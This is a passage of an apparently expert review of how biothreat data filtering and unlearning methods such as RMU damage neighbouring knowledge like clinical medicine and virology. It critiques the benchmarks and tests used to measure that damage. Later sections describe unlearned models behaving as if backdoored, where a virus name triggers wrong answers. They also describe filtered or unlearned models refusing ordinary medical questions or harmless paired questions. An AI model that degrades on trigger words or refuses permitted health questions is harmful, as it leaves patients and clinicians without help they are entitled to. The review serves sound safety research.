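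A filter can only remove knowledge that the model would otherwise have learned. Because few documents contain rare facts, a small model is least likely to have learned them and a filter is most likely to remove them. A small filtered model may therefore match its unfiltered twin on the treatment of an uncommon infection because neither model has learned it. A larger model might learn the treatment from the same unfiltered text, so filtering could cause a loss that the small model didn't show. A finding of no loss in a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one.

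Strong models, by contrast, score lower than they should because of faulty questions. Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models of 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The models scored between 55% and 60% on MMLU virology as a whole, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. The apparent room for improvement was therefore largely due to the faulty questions. Even a model that knew everything about virology would lose a third of the marks to wrong answer keys.

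Newer models are stronger still, so most of the sound questions are probably now too easy to reveal a loss. The answer to an easy question appears in so many documents that a strong model can learn it even after heavy filtering. Two models could both score 93% on such questions even if one knows far more about unusual infections. The questions need to be hard but not impossible for the twin, and an evaluator can't use a raw score on a test with this many errors to tell whether they are.

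### Testing a filter on its own examples

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. They then compared the classifiers by F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

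The same two sets of questions defined "harmful" and "harmless" at the start and, after models were trained on the filtered data, measured how well the filtering had worked. A classifier could do well at both stages by keeping text that resembles an MMLU answer and removing most other technical biology. Treatment guidelines and outbreak reports don't resemble either set very closely, so the comparison doesn't show whether the classifier would keep or remove them.

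This circularity doesn't seem to have determined which filter Chen and colleagues used, because they chose their final filter by how the trained models performed. The classifier with the best F1, at 0.96, did poorly in the real training runs, where adding it as a second step slightly increased the model's harmful knowledge. They suggest this happened because real training documents differ too much from the generated ones.

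But Chen and colleagues also used MMLU to choose the filter. They compared filters by how much WMDP knowledge each removed for a given loss on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, then reported the chosen filter's MMLU scores as evidence that it did little harm. A filter chosen for its score on a test will tend to look slightly better on that test than on a new one. The margins they report are small, so this effect probably matters less here than the limits of what MMLU covers. They selected the filter for preserving the science in MMLU, and nobody checked whether it also preserved the knowledge that clinicians use.

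O'Brien and colleagues' classifier has a milder form of the same problem. Its harmless training examples included text on economics, physics, chemistry and law, which Li and colleagues had collected for other experiments. MMLU tests all four subjects, so the classifier was trained to keep text on a good part of the benchmark, but it had no such collection for clinical medicine. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using a test whose questions come from a source that wasn't used to build or choose the filter.

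### Recognising a fact is not the same as using it

Even a perfect set of multiple-choice questions would test only part of what users need. If a question asks which drug treats influenza and the options are oseltamivir, an antibiotic, an antifungal and a drug for worms, a model can answer by recognising one name. A doctor is more likely to ask what to give a patient who has had flu for three days and has failing kidneys. To answer that, the model has to recall the drug without a list, judge whether it is still worth starting, and reduce the dose for the kidneys.

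Other models' results on WMDP-Bio suggest that recall is harder than recognition. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% with the answer options shown and 46% without them. The scoring method and the set of questions also changed, so recall doesn't explain all of the difference.

Small losses also compound when a task needs several facts at once. Suppose a case requires five facts, a mistake on any one makes the answer wrong, and filtering lowers the model's chance of knowing each from 95% to 85%. A test of single facts would show a 10-point loss, but the chance of getting the whole case right would fall from 77% (0.95⁵) to 44% (0.85⁵). This calculation treats the facts as independent, which real facts are not, so the true drop could be smaller. A fact-by-fact score will still generally understate the loss on such tasks.

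For other tasks, a fact-by-fact score may overstate the damage. Outbreak work is largely procedure and arithmetic, so a model that has lost much of its knowledge of virology might do it as well as before. Teaching also depends heavily on skills that MMLU doesn't measure, such as noticing that a pupil thinks viruses are small bacteria. We therefore can't tell from MMLU scores whether filtering has made a model worse at any of these jobs.

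### What can be said for MMLU

O'Brien and colleagues accept that multiple choice has limits, but they defend it as a standardised and scalable way to measure what a model knows. The format suits their base models, which were trained on some instruction-style text during annealing but did not go through the separate stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. A base model asked to advise on a patient may continue the text with another question. Multiple choice also needs no expert graders, and a common benchmark lets readers compare studies.

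O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether their filtered models scored lower only because they had less training on the multiple-choice format, since a filter could remove exam-style biology text. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio without the guessable questions, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, so the filtered model's lower score reflected missing knowledge.

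MMLU can also catch serious damage. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the main loss was on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. A developer who saw a large drop there would know something had gone wrong, so MMLU is worth running as a first check on every filtered model.

These are good reasons to use multiple choice, but not to rely on MMLU's topics. Questions on hepatitis B treatment and flu surveillance could use the same format, cost no more to run and work equally well with base models. O'Brien and colleagues built a new test by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with instructions to avoid making the correct option the longest. Someone could do the same with treatment guidelines and have doctors check the questions.

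Questions written by experts cost more. Li and colleagues report that the datasets and tests for WMDP cost over $200,000, which is about $55 for each of its 3,668 questions. At that rate, 500 questions on the topics a filter affects would cost roughly $30,000. O'Brien and colleagues' contract for the computing power to pretrain their models was $476,000, so a test of this size would have added about 6% to that cost.

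The argument from base models also stops applying once the models can follow instructions. A developer will train a model to do this before releasing it for doctors or teachers, and can train the unfiltered twin the same way. Both models can then answer a doctor's question in full, and experts can grade the answers.

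## What filtering studies found about retained and lost capability

O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trained models without biothreat text and found little damage on general tests, but neither group directly tested clinical care, outbreak response or teaching. Two studies from 2026 compared filtered models with matching unfiltered models on medical questions, and both found large losses. Because those studies filtered out medical text on purpose, they help show which tests can detect a loss, but not how much medical knowledge a model loses by accident when biothreat text is filtered out.

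### Biothreat filtering at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text, then trained models of the same design on filtered versions of the corpus. For these models, they used a little of the remaining text twice so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The table shows their scores as chance-adjusted retention. The first WMDP-Bio score leaves out the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second is for the version of the benchmark that hides the options.

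| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | Retention | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | Retention | MMLU | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | | 36.34% | | 44.92% | |
| Strong (blocklist in both stages) | 35.37% | 0.58 | 24.44% | −0.05 | 43.21% | 0.91 |
| Weak (blocklist in pretraining, classifier added in annealing) | 33.99% | 0.50 | 26.77% | 0.16 | 44.82% | 0.99 |
| Classifier added in both stages | 35.25% | 0.57 | 25.74% | 0.07 | 43.91% | 0.95 |
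| Classifier added in pretraining only | 36.75% | 0.65 | 25.19% | 0.02 | 43.16% | 0.91 |

The measured loss from the strong filter depends heavily on the test format. The model kept 58% of its twin's above-chance score with the answer options shown, but did no better than guessing with them hidden. Some of that 58% is probably skill at multiple choice rather than knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to suppress the unwanted knowledge further. The training often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions.

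The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The unfiltered model scored only 20 points above chance, so the drop amounts to about 9% of its above-chance performance. The margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about ±1.2 points, so the particular choice of questions probably doesn't explain the drop.

It's less clear where the drop occurred. On a test of 14,042 questions, 1.7 points is about 240 questions. If they were all in the eight biological and medical subjects, which have 1,565 questions in total, the model's score in those subjects would have fallen about 15 points. If they were spread over all 57 subjects, the change in any one subject would be too small to notice. O'Brien and colleagues plot biology and non-biology scores separately and describe the effects on general capabilities as minor. That makes a large loss in school and college biology unlikely,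 but a clinical loss could still be hidden in the non-biology score, which covers 53 subjects.

The comparison also relies on one trained model per filter, so ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of the differences. This variation appears substantial. Under the weak filter, the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 47.08% to 54.05%. There is no obvious reason for a biology filter to improve this score, although the replacement documents might have helped. The LAMBADA increase accounts for nearly all of the rise in the weakly filtered model's average score on general benchmarks.

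MMLU scores don't follow the amount of text removed either. Using the classifier in both pretraining and annealing removes fewer documents than the weak filter does, yet the model trained that way scored lower on MMLU (43.91% versus 44.82%). Differences of about a point between these models are therefore weak evidence about the effects of filtering.

How the annealing data was filtered may matter more. The two models whose annealing data was filtered with the blocklist alone both scored about 43.2% on MMLU, and the two whose annealing data was also filtered with the classifier scored higher. This pattern is consistent with scientific text having the most influence late in training, but four models are too few to establish that.

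### Answering with the paper open

The loss depends heavily on whether the model has a document to read. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on the 1,000 questions that Claude had written from abstracts, first without the abstracts (closed-book) and then with them (open-book). They had asked Claude for questions that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract.

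Filtering had therefore removed facts but not the ability to read about them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users a database of the sensitive knowledge and withhold it from everyone else. A hospital could similarly supply its own treatment guidelines.

But these questions were easy by design, because the model had just read a short text containing the answer. To answer a doctor's question, a model may have to find the right page of a long guideline, notice that the patient's kidney disease changes the dose, and use background facts that the guideline leaves out. Someone also has to choose the document, and if a traveller has a fever and a rash, a model that has never learned about the disease causing them may not look it up. The open-book result is probably close to the best case for a filtered model, so an evaluator should also test cases where the model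 has to find the document itself.

Developers worried that attackers will also supply documents can add circuit breaking, further training that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues found that this safeguard made models less likely to answer biothreat questions correctly, even when the abstract contained the answer. They did not test whether it also interfered with reading harmless clinical text. If it did, pasting in a guideline would no longer make up for what the filter had removed, so evaluators should run the open-book test on the model with all its safeguards in place.

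### Anthropic's filter and where the damage began

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch at Anthropic. They drew the filtered training set from a larger pool so both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. In the pair they report in most detail, the WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a retention of 0.67. If the ±0.4 points reported for each score is a standard error, the 95% range for retention is roughly 0.56 to 0.78.

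They found no significant drop on the harmless tests, but these did not include a separate medical test. They read samples of the documents the filter flagged and judged them to be the harmful material they wanted to remove. That suggests fewer false positives than a blocklist would produce, though the post gives no error rate for real training documents.

The prose and code tests could hardly have detected a medical loss. They use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, averaged over all its tokens. The post's score for them is 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to its twin's, so a score of 1 means no change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that antiviral drugs make up one token in 10,000 and that filtering makes the model 20 times less likely to predict each of them. The average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, then rises by

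$$\frac{\ln 20}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

and the score falls from 1 to 0.9997. The model would have become nearly useless on those drugs, and the test would still have found no loss.

When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the models lost ability mainly in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the removed text, while mathematics scores rose and fell without a clear pattern. Much of infectious-disease medicine is even closer to that text than a typical college biology question, so knowledge of it could plausibly decline first. The published results can't confirm this, but an evaluator with access to the models could easily check by running a medical test at each filtering threshold.

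Both models also had little knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues describe them only as medium-sized, and the result may not hold for the much larger models that doctors use.

### Removing medicine on purpose

Rathi and Radford did not have the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they filtered out medical knowledge as a stand-in. The loss of medical knowledge was therefore the goal of the filtering rather than a side effect. Because they knew this knowledge should be gone, their results show which tests detected the loss.

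The experiments compared document filtering, which drops every document that a classifier judges medical, with two versions of token filtering, which targets only the medical words and phrases. With loss masking, the model still reads those words but does not learn to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces the words, so the model neither reads them nor learns to predict them.

In models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford tested filters that removed 3% to 50% of tokens. Token filtering consistently reduced medical capability just as much while reducing biology capability less.

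They express the size of the effect as a compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well}}$$

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Compute in this set-up grows with roughly the square of model size, because larger models also train on more text. On medical text, the token-filtered model was therefore about as good as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as good as one with 330 million. The 22 million estimate is below the size of the smallest models tested, which had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

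The slowdown grew with model size for both methods, but this does not show that every accidental loss also grows. When Rathi and Radford filtered very aggressively, larger models could still use the remaining data to learn much of the material they were meant to keep. A larger model might therefore recover the basics of vaccination but fall further behind its twin on rare infections.

### Which tests noticed the missing medicine

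Exam questions revealed the loss, but only in larger models that had first been trained to answer multiple-choice questions. Models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for a useful comparison, even without filtering. Rathi and Radford trained the largest models on 122,000 practice examples, which raised accuracy on similar questions from 23% to 66%. Without this training, the unfiltered model might well have scored near chance on the medical exams too, which would have hidden the loss.

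After this training, models made with either document or token filtering scored near chance on MedQA, which has clinical questions in the style of the United States licensing exam, and on MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Both did so despite the huge difference in compute slowdown. Scores can't fall much below chance, so when two models both score near chance, an exam can't show how much worse one of them is.

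Token filtering and document filtering differed much more clearly in written answers. Rathi and Radford gave the models questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions that people commonly search for online, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. With token filtering, answers were about 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model's and about 4 times less relevant and coherent. A caption in the same paper instead gives figures of up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for relevance and coherence. Document filtering did less damage. On similar questions that weren't medical, none of the models lost much.

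The answers also showed how the models failed, which an exam score could not. Some were gibberish, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Others were fluent but wrong, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A patient would probably reject the claim about bone cysts but could believe the one about dry lips. A language model judged the answers, so the ratings don't show how dangerous doctors would have found the mistakes.

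One remedy is to train the filtered model to decline questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused held-out medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model generalised poorly and refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

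Filtered models were also poor at telling text on infectious disease from text on neurology, two topics that the filter had removed together. So a model that has lost a broad area may recognise that a question falls in that area but not which part of it. A clinical product built on such a model would decline too many questions or guess too often. Evaluators should therefore record refusals separately from wrong answers, since the two have very different consequences for a patient.

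### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Medicine is close to what a biothreat filter targets, but is not itself the target. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured damage to a neighbouring field in finer detail than an exam can. Like Rathi and Radford, they removed medicine and hoped to keep biology. Their filter dropped documents, starting with the most medical, until it had removed 20% of the corpus's tokens.

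The researchers then added suppression to the training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which made it worse at predicting them. They compared this with document filtering alone, token filtering, and RMU applied to the filtered model after training.

Instead of counting correct answers, they measured how unlikely each model found the text of the right answer. This can change even when the model's choice of answer does not, which makes it useful for small models that score near chance. The table shows the increase in this loss relative to the unfiltered model, at about a billion parameters. A higher number is worse, except in the medical column, where damage is the goal:

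| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Document filtering did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine, and almost none to the other subjects. Rathi and Radford had found little or no change in the number of biology questions their models answered correctly. The studies' different filters may explain the discrepancy, but a count of correct answers also likely misses damage of this size. If a biothreat filter affects medicine in the same way, an MMLU average would barely change.

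The one-third figure should not be applied to a biothreat filter, which removes much less text and has a different target. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained only one model for each condition. But for every method and at all four model sizes they tried, the damage was worst in medicine, then biology, then everything else.

Token filtering does not look more selective than document filtering here, since the damage to biology is again about a third of the damage to medicine. This doesn't quite contradict Rathi and Radford, because to match token filtering's damage to medicine, Glarou and Jaggi would have had to remove many more documents, which would probably have done more damage to biology.

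They also measured how well the models predicted general web text. Document filtering improved this slightly, by 0.02. The test used only documents that the filter's own classifier would keep, and the filtered model had trained on more of those. A developer who checks for damage on filtered text will tend to find none, because the test also lacks the useful documents that the filter wrongly removes.

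The clearest example of a general measure failing comes from Glarou and Jaggi's comparison of two versions of the suppression method, using models with 113 million parameters. During training, a program called the optimiser keeps running statistics on past adjustments to the model. One version kept separate statistics for ordinary training and suppression, while the other shared them. Compared with the unfiltered model, loss on biology papers was 0.57 higher with separate statistics and 25.60 higher with shared ones. Loss on general text differed by only 0.01 between the two versions, so it would not have revealed the severe damage that sharing did to the model's performance on biology.

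Other studies of removal during training measured related subjects but did not isolate medicine. *Beyond Data Filtering* removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. It reports one average loss for related knowledge, covering medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. If the loss on medicine rose by 0.3 and the other two stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.1. Its stronger filter deliberately removed all three related categories, so a decline in those subjects would not be a side effect.

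*Gradient Routing* (2024) removed virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by steering what the model learned from 20 chosen tokens into one part of the network. The tokens included "vaccine", "influenza", "antibodies" and "bacteria", which doctors and biology teachers use often. Even after retraining on virology text, the loss was 0.182 higher on WMDP's forget set and 0.032 higher on general educational web pages. The larger increase on the forget set shows that the removal targeted virology, but loss on virology papers and general web pages is a poor guide to whether the model could still explain a flu vaccine.

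### A filtered model with a health score but no twin

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, seem at first to provide the missing evidence. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from their pretraining data and reported their scores on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. The models are capable and can hold a conversation, so they avoid many of the weaknesses of small research models.

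A good score on such a test does show that a filtered model has not lost medicine as thoroughly as Rathi and Radford's did, because a model with that much loss could not give useful answers to a wide range of health questions. So a developer can filter out hazardous biology and still produce a model that is helpful on health.

This doesn't show that filtering did no harm, because there is no otherwise identical unfiltered model to compare with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the conversations concern infections that the filter affected, and that filtering cut the model's score on those from 60% to 30%. The overall score would fall by 1.5 points. Without the unfiltered model, no one would know about the drop, and even with it, the drop might be mistaken for noise.

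Comparing gpt-oss with another OpenAI model doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because two released models usually differ in size, training data and later training. Any of these could easily change a health score more than the filter does. The filtered model could be better at medicine than the other model and still be worse than it would have been without the filter.

An outsider could learn a little more by scoring gpt-oss and several similar models on infectious disease and on equally hard control items, such as questions about fractures. If gpt-oss matched the others on fractures but trailed them by 10 points on viral hepatitis, there would be good reason to suspect the filter. This would still be weaker evidence than a comparison with an unfiltered twin, because developers also choose different medical text for other reasons. But it would help identify the topics where a loss is most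 likely, which a single health score can't do.

### Is broad filtering worth the cost?

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company decided against filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found that removing only very specific information had fairly small effects on what its models could do in those fields. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought effective filtering would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, and he was not convinced that the lower risk would justify the harm to useful science.

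He also expected filtering to matter less as models learn to do their own research with search tools. The open-book result supports this, because if a filtered model can answer once it has the right paper, an attacker whose model can search depends less on what the model remembers. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that monitor the model's use, which it can update when attackers find a new way around them.

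Kyle O'Brien, *Deep Ignorance*'s first author, replied that the account left out what others would need to judge it. He asked how much harmless knowledge was lost for each reduction in dangerous capability, how carefully Anthropic had built the filter, and whether it had replaced the removed documents. He also asked which tests it had used, and whether it had run the broad-filtering experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He wrote that in his own group's work, replacing the flagged documents with more general biology text had repaired most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

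These positions conflict less than they seem to. Wei assessed whether filtering could make a highly capable model with tools unhelpful to someone building a weapon. O'Brien's group tried to keep a much smaller, open-weight model from knowing the material. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its other safeguards, so a partial defence is worth more there. A filter could therefore be worthwhile for an open model but not for a closed one.

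Neither Wei nor O'Brien gave much evidence of how much filtering harms useful work. Wei claimed that it does great harm to science, and he knows of unpublished work, but he published no figures, so his claim is hard to assess. O'Brien's evidence that the damage can be repaired comes largely from MMLU's biology questions, which don't test clinical care.

O'Brien also suggested that a developer could avoid much of the trade-off by releasing a filtered model to the general public and continuing to train a copy on the removed material for registered users such as biologists. Rathi and Radford likewise propose a filtered public model and a fully capable one for trusted users. Their results suggest that a developer could add the removed knowledge back fairly efficiently, without training a second model from scratch.

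That plan works best if few people need the removed knowledge. Biologists who study dangerous viruses are a small group and could reasonably register. Nurses, family doctors and local health officials are far more numerous, and many would use the public model because it was the one they had. A fuller version would help a nurse with a question about hepatitis B only if her hospital had already arranged access.

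## What unlearning studies found about damage to related knowledge

Unlearning changes how a model handles a subject it has already learned, so it can cause different damage from filtering. The best-documented case is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP. RMU lowered one model's average MMLU score by one point while reducing its virology score to the level of random guessing. Later studies found that unlearned models could also fail questions unrelated to viruses when a virus's name appeared in them.

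### How RMU works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a set of activations for every token up to the next. RMU interferes partway up. Li and colleagues choose one layer, such as layer 7 in Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They keep a frozen copy of the original model, draw a random direction **u**, and repeat these steps for a few hundred batches of text:

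1. Run a passage from the forget set through the model and measure how far each token's activations are from a fixed point in the direction **u**.
2. Run a passage from the retain set through both the model and the frozen copy, and measure how far apart their activations are.
3. Adjust the chosen layer and the two below it so that both distances shrink.

The full formula adds the two squared distances, each averaged over the tokens in a passage:

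$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ are the activations for token *t* in the changed model and the frozen copy. The forget and retain passages are $x_f$ and $x_r$, and their lengths in tokens are $L_f$ and $L_r$. The number *c* sets the size of the target activations, and α is the weight on the retain term. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used *c* = 6.5 and α = 1,200.

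The early version, CUT, steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice. Li and colleagues later found that CUT worked because the training had made the activations much larger, which later layers process poorly, and not because of the direction. Dang, Pham and colleagues argue mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) that this steering lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. So RMU works by disrupting the model's processing of a subject, and may leave the knowledge in place.

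### One point on MMLU, 26 points on virology

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models, removing biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge together. The table gives accuracy before and after, and the last row is chance-adjusted retention, calculated from their virology scores:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
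| All of MMLU | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| Virology retention | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.37 |

After RMU, Zephyr-7B lost 26.5 points in virology, which alone lowered its MMLU average by only 0.3 points. It lost 4.9 points in college biology, or seven questions out of 144. A reader who saw only the MMLU average, or even the average and the college biology score, would have concluded that RMU was precise.

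The virology loss is probably worse than it looks from the 26.5-point drop. So many of the subject's answer keys are wrong that even GPT-4 scored only 58.2%. Zephyr-7B was therefore already close to the highest score it could realistically get before unlearning, and it scored barely above chance afterwards.

Li and colleagues treat the fall in virology as a flaw, although a developer might have wanted it. They write that RMU "unlearns too much" because it removes introductory virology, and they ask for more precise methods. But in the abstract of the published version, they describe general capabilities "in areas such as biology" as maintained, and a summary on the Center for AI Safety's website describes MMLU accuracy after CUT as "nearly untouched". Both descriptions fit the averages, but a hospital that relied on them would not learn that the virology score fell.

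### Why nearby topics get caught

The forget term in the formula applies to every token in a forget-set paper, so it disrupts how the model processes "patients" and "fever" as well as the names of dangerous viruses. Only the retain term can counteract this for the harmless words, and only where the retain set contains similar text. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which contains much less text about clinical virology than about history or sport.

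"The WMDP Benchmark", which introduced the unlearning method RMU, compiled a retain set of biology papers but did not use it in training. RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text, because similar text taught the model some of what RMU was meant to remove. The paper released the unused set for future methods that might make better use of it.

Li and colleagues found that activations on those biology papers stayed close to the original model's, at least in Yi-34B, which is some evidence that RMU spares general biology. But the keyword exclusions probably removed many papers on treating viral infections from this set, so the check provides little evidence about the clinical text most at risk.

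The forget set also contains useful material. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) prints one of its texts, an ordinary account of how COVID-19 spread in early 2020, with case counts and the groups most likely to fall severely ill. The paper's method trains a model towards a written target. For this text, the target included avoiding any mention of clusters or case fatality rates, which a health department could hardly leave out when discussing an outbreak.

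Harmless and unwanted subjects also overlap inside the model. *RepSelect* (2026) broke the activations on forget-set text into their main directions of variation. The largest directions encoded common concepts and also explained most of the variation on retain-set text, while the smaller ones were more specific to the forget set. Strongly altering the large directions will disturb how the model processes both kinds of text, so *RepSelect* suppresses them before each update.

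Scoring unlearning methods on WMDP may encourage broad damage. For 92.9% of WMDP-Bio questions, *SHRED* (2026) found at least one of the longer words from the correct answer in the forget papers. But many of these matches were coincidental, and *SHRED* concludes that a substantial share of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the papers. If so, a method can't reach chance on WMDP just by removing what is in the papers. It also has to suppress the surrounding subject, and the developer who does this most thoroughly gets the best WMDP score.

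Unlearning private patient information also damages medically related knowledge, though this is a different task from removing biothreat knowledge. *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) tested four unlearning methods on 70,560 question-answer pairs from 8,820 patient notes. Unlearning individual patients also eroded the model's knowledge of other patients with the same condition.

### Adding a virus name to a harmless question

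College biology held up fairly well under RMU, but its questions rarely mention the viruses in the forget set. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested the effect of mentioning one. They took MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", which is common in the forget papers. The question and the correct answer stayed the same. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct.

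The change should make most questions slightly easier, since SARS-CoV-2 is obviously the wrong answer to them. The original Zephyr-7B did generally improve, but the version unlearned with RMU fell by nearly 30% in college biology and by 28% across MMLU. Thaker and colleagues describe the result as near random, so these are presumably percentage points. Its virology score fell less, but was already at about chance.

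They also tested RMU combined with a form of adversarial training meant to make unlearning harder to undo. That model scored below chance in every reported category. Scrambled processing alone should produce scores of about 25%, so a lower score suggests that the model favored wrong answers. An evaluator who repeats the test should record which options the model picks, because a model that keeps choosing the virus has a different fault from one that picks at random.

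Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, made almost the same change and tested nine unlearning methods. They report each fall as a share of the original model's accuracy:

| Method | Fall in accuracy with the virus name added |
|---|---|
| RMU | 19.0% |
| Two variants of RMU | 20.8% and 30.2% |
| Six methods based on preference optimisation | 27.8% to 58.4% (average 43.3%) |

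Preference optimisation trains a model to be less likely to give the forget-set answers, sometimes by training it to prefer a reply such as "I don't know". It did much worse here than RMU and its variants.

For RMU, a 19% drop from Zephyr-7B's original 58% is about 11 points, far less than the 28 points that Thaker and colleagues found. Dang and colleagues trained their own unlearned models, and differences in training may explain the gap. The size of the effect is uncertain, but even 11 points is a large drop for one irrelevant word to cause.

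This damage did not show up on ordinary tests. The RMU model in the same study scored within a point of the original on eight standard benchmarks of common sense, science and reading, none of which was designed to put forget-set terms in its questions.

Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The forget term trains the model to produce scrambled activations whenever certain words appear, and the model then does so in harmless questions too. In their simplified account, the virus name adds random noise with variance η to the activations, and the output shifts by a random amount Δ:

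$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \eta\, J^{\top} J)$$

*J* measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations. On this account, a larger *c* in the RMU formula should make a model more fragile, because it makes the scrambled activations larger. Accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as *c* rose. A developer who raises *c* to remove more knowledge may therefore make the model more likely to get harmless questions wrong, without standard tests showing it.

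They also propose adding a little random noise to the retain-set activations during training to make the model less sensitive to the trigger words. This repair recovered 34% of the lost accuracy for RMU, over 80% for each of the two variants, and 52% on average for the preference methods. But the repaired models generally regained more of the removed knowledge after further training on harmless text.

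### A clinical question that names a pathogen

A woman who is 34 weeks pregnant and has tested positive for SARS-CoV-2 might ask whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. A doctor would tell her to avoid it because of the pregnancy, whatever her test result, but her question would mention the virus because it is part of her history. Thaker and colleagues created this situation artificially by putting a forget-set term in a harmless question.

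Real clinical text contains far more such terms than the altered exam questions. A patient's record may name hepatitis B in the problem list, the drug history and every blood test, even when the patient has come in with a broken wrist. A health department's list of cases names the pathogen on every row. Doctors can't avoid the trigger by rephrasing, because leaving out an infection could make the advice unsafe.

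The exam experiments don't show how much damage this would do. The virus name was an answer option in those experiments, which may confuse a model more than a mention in a patient's history would. But repeated mentions of the name could make the problem worse. A test on realistic cases would settle both points.

Written answers can show what a model's failures look like, which multiple-choice scores don't. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) compares free-text answers before and after unlearning and prints examples that scored 7 or more before and 1 afterwards. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, one unlearned model repeated the word "here". The example for RMU is a question about how virology relates to medicine, molecular biology and biochemistry, which a biology student might well ask. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common such failures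 are.

Thaker and colleagues found another problem when one message contains two questions. Using a test about invented authors, they asked about one author the model was supposed to forget and one it was supposed to remember. A model trained to forget by preference optimisation refused to answer either question, though it could answer the one about the retained author alone. A method that uses a classifier to spot forbidden questions let both through. A nurse who asks about a wound dressing and a viral infection in one message could get no answer to either question from a model that refuses like the first one.

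### Newer methods and the tests behind them

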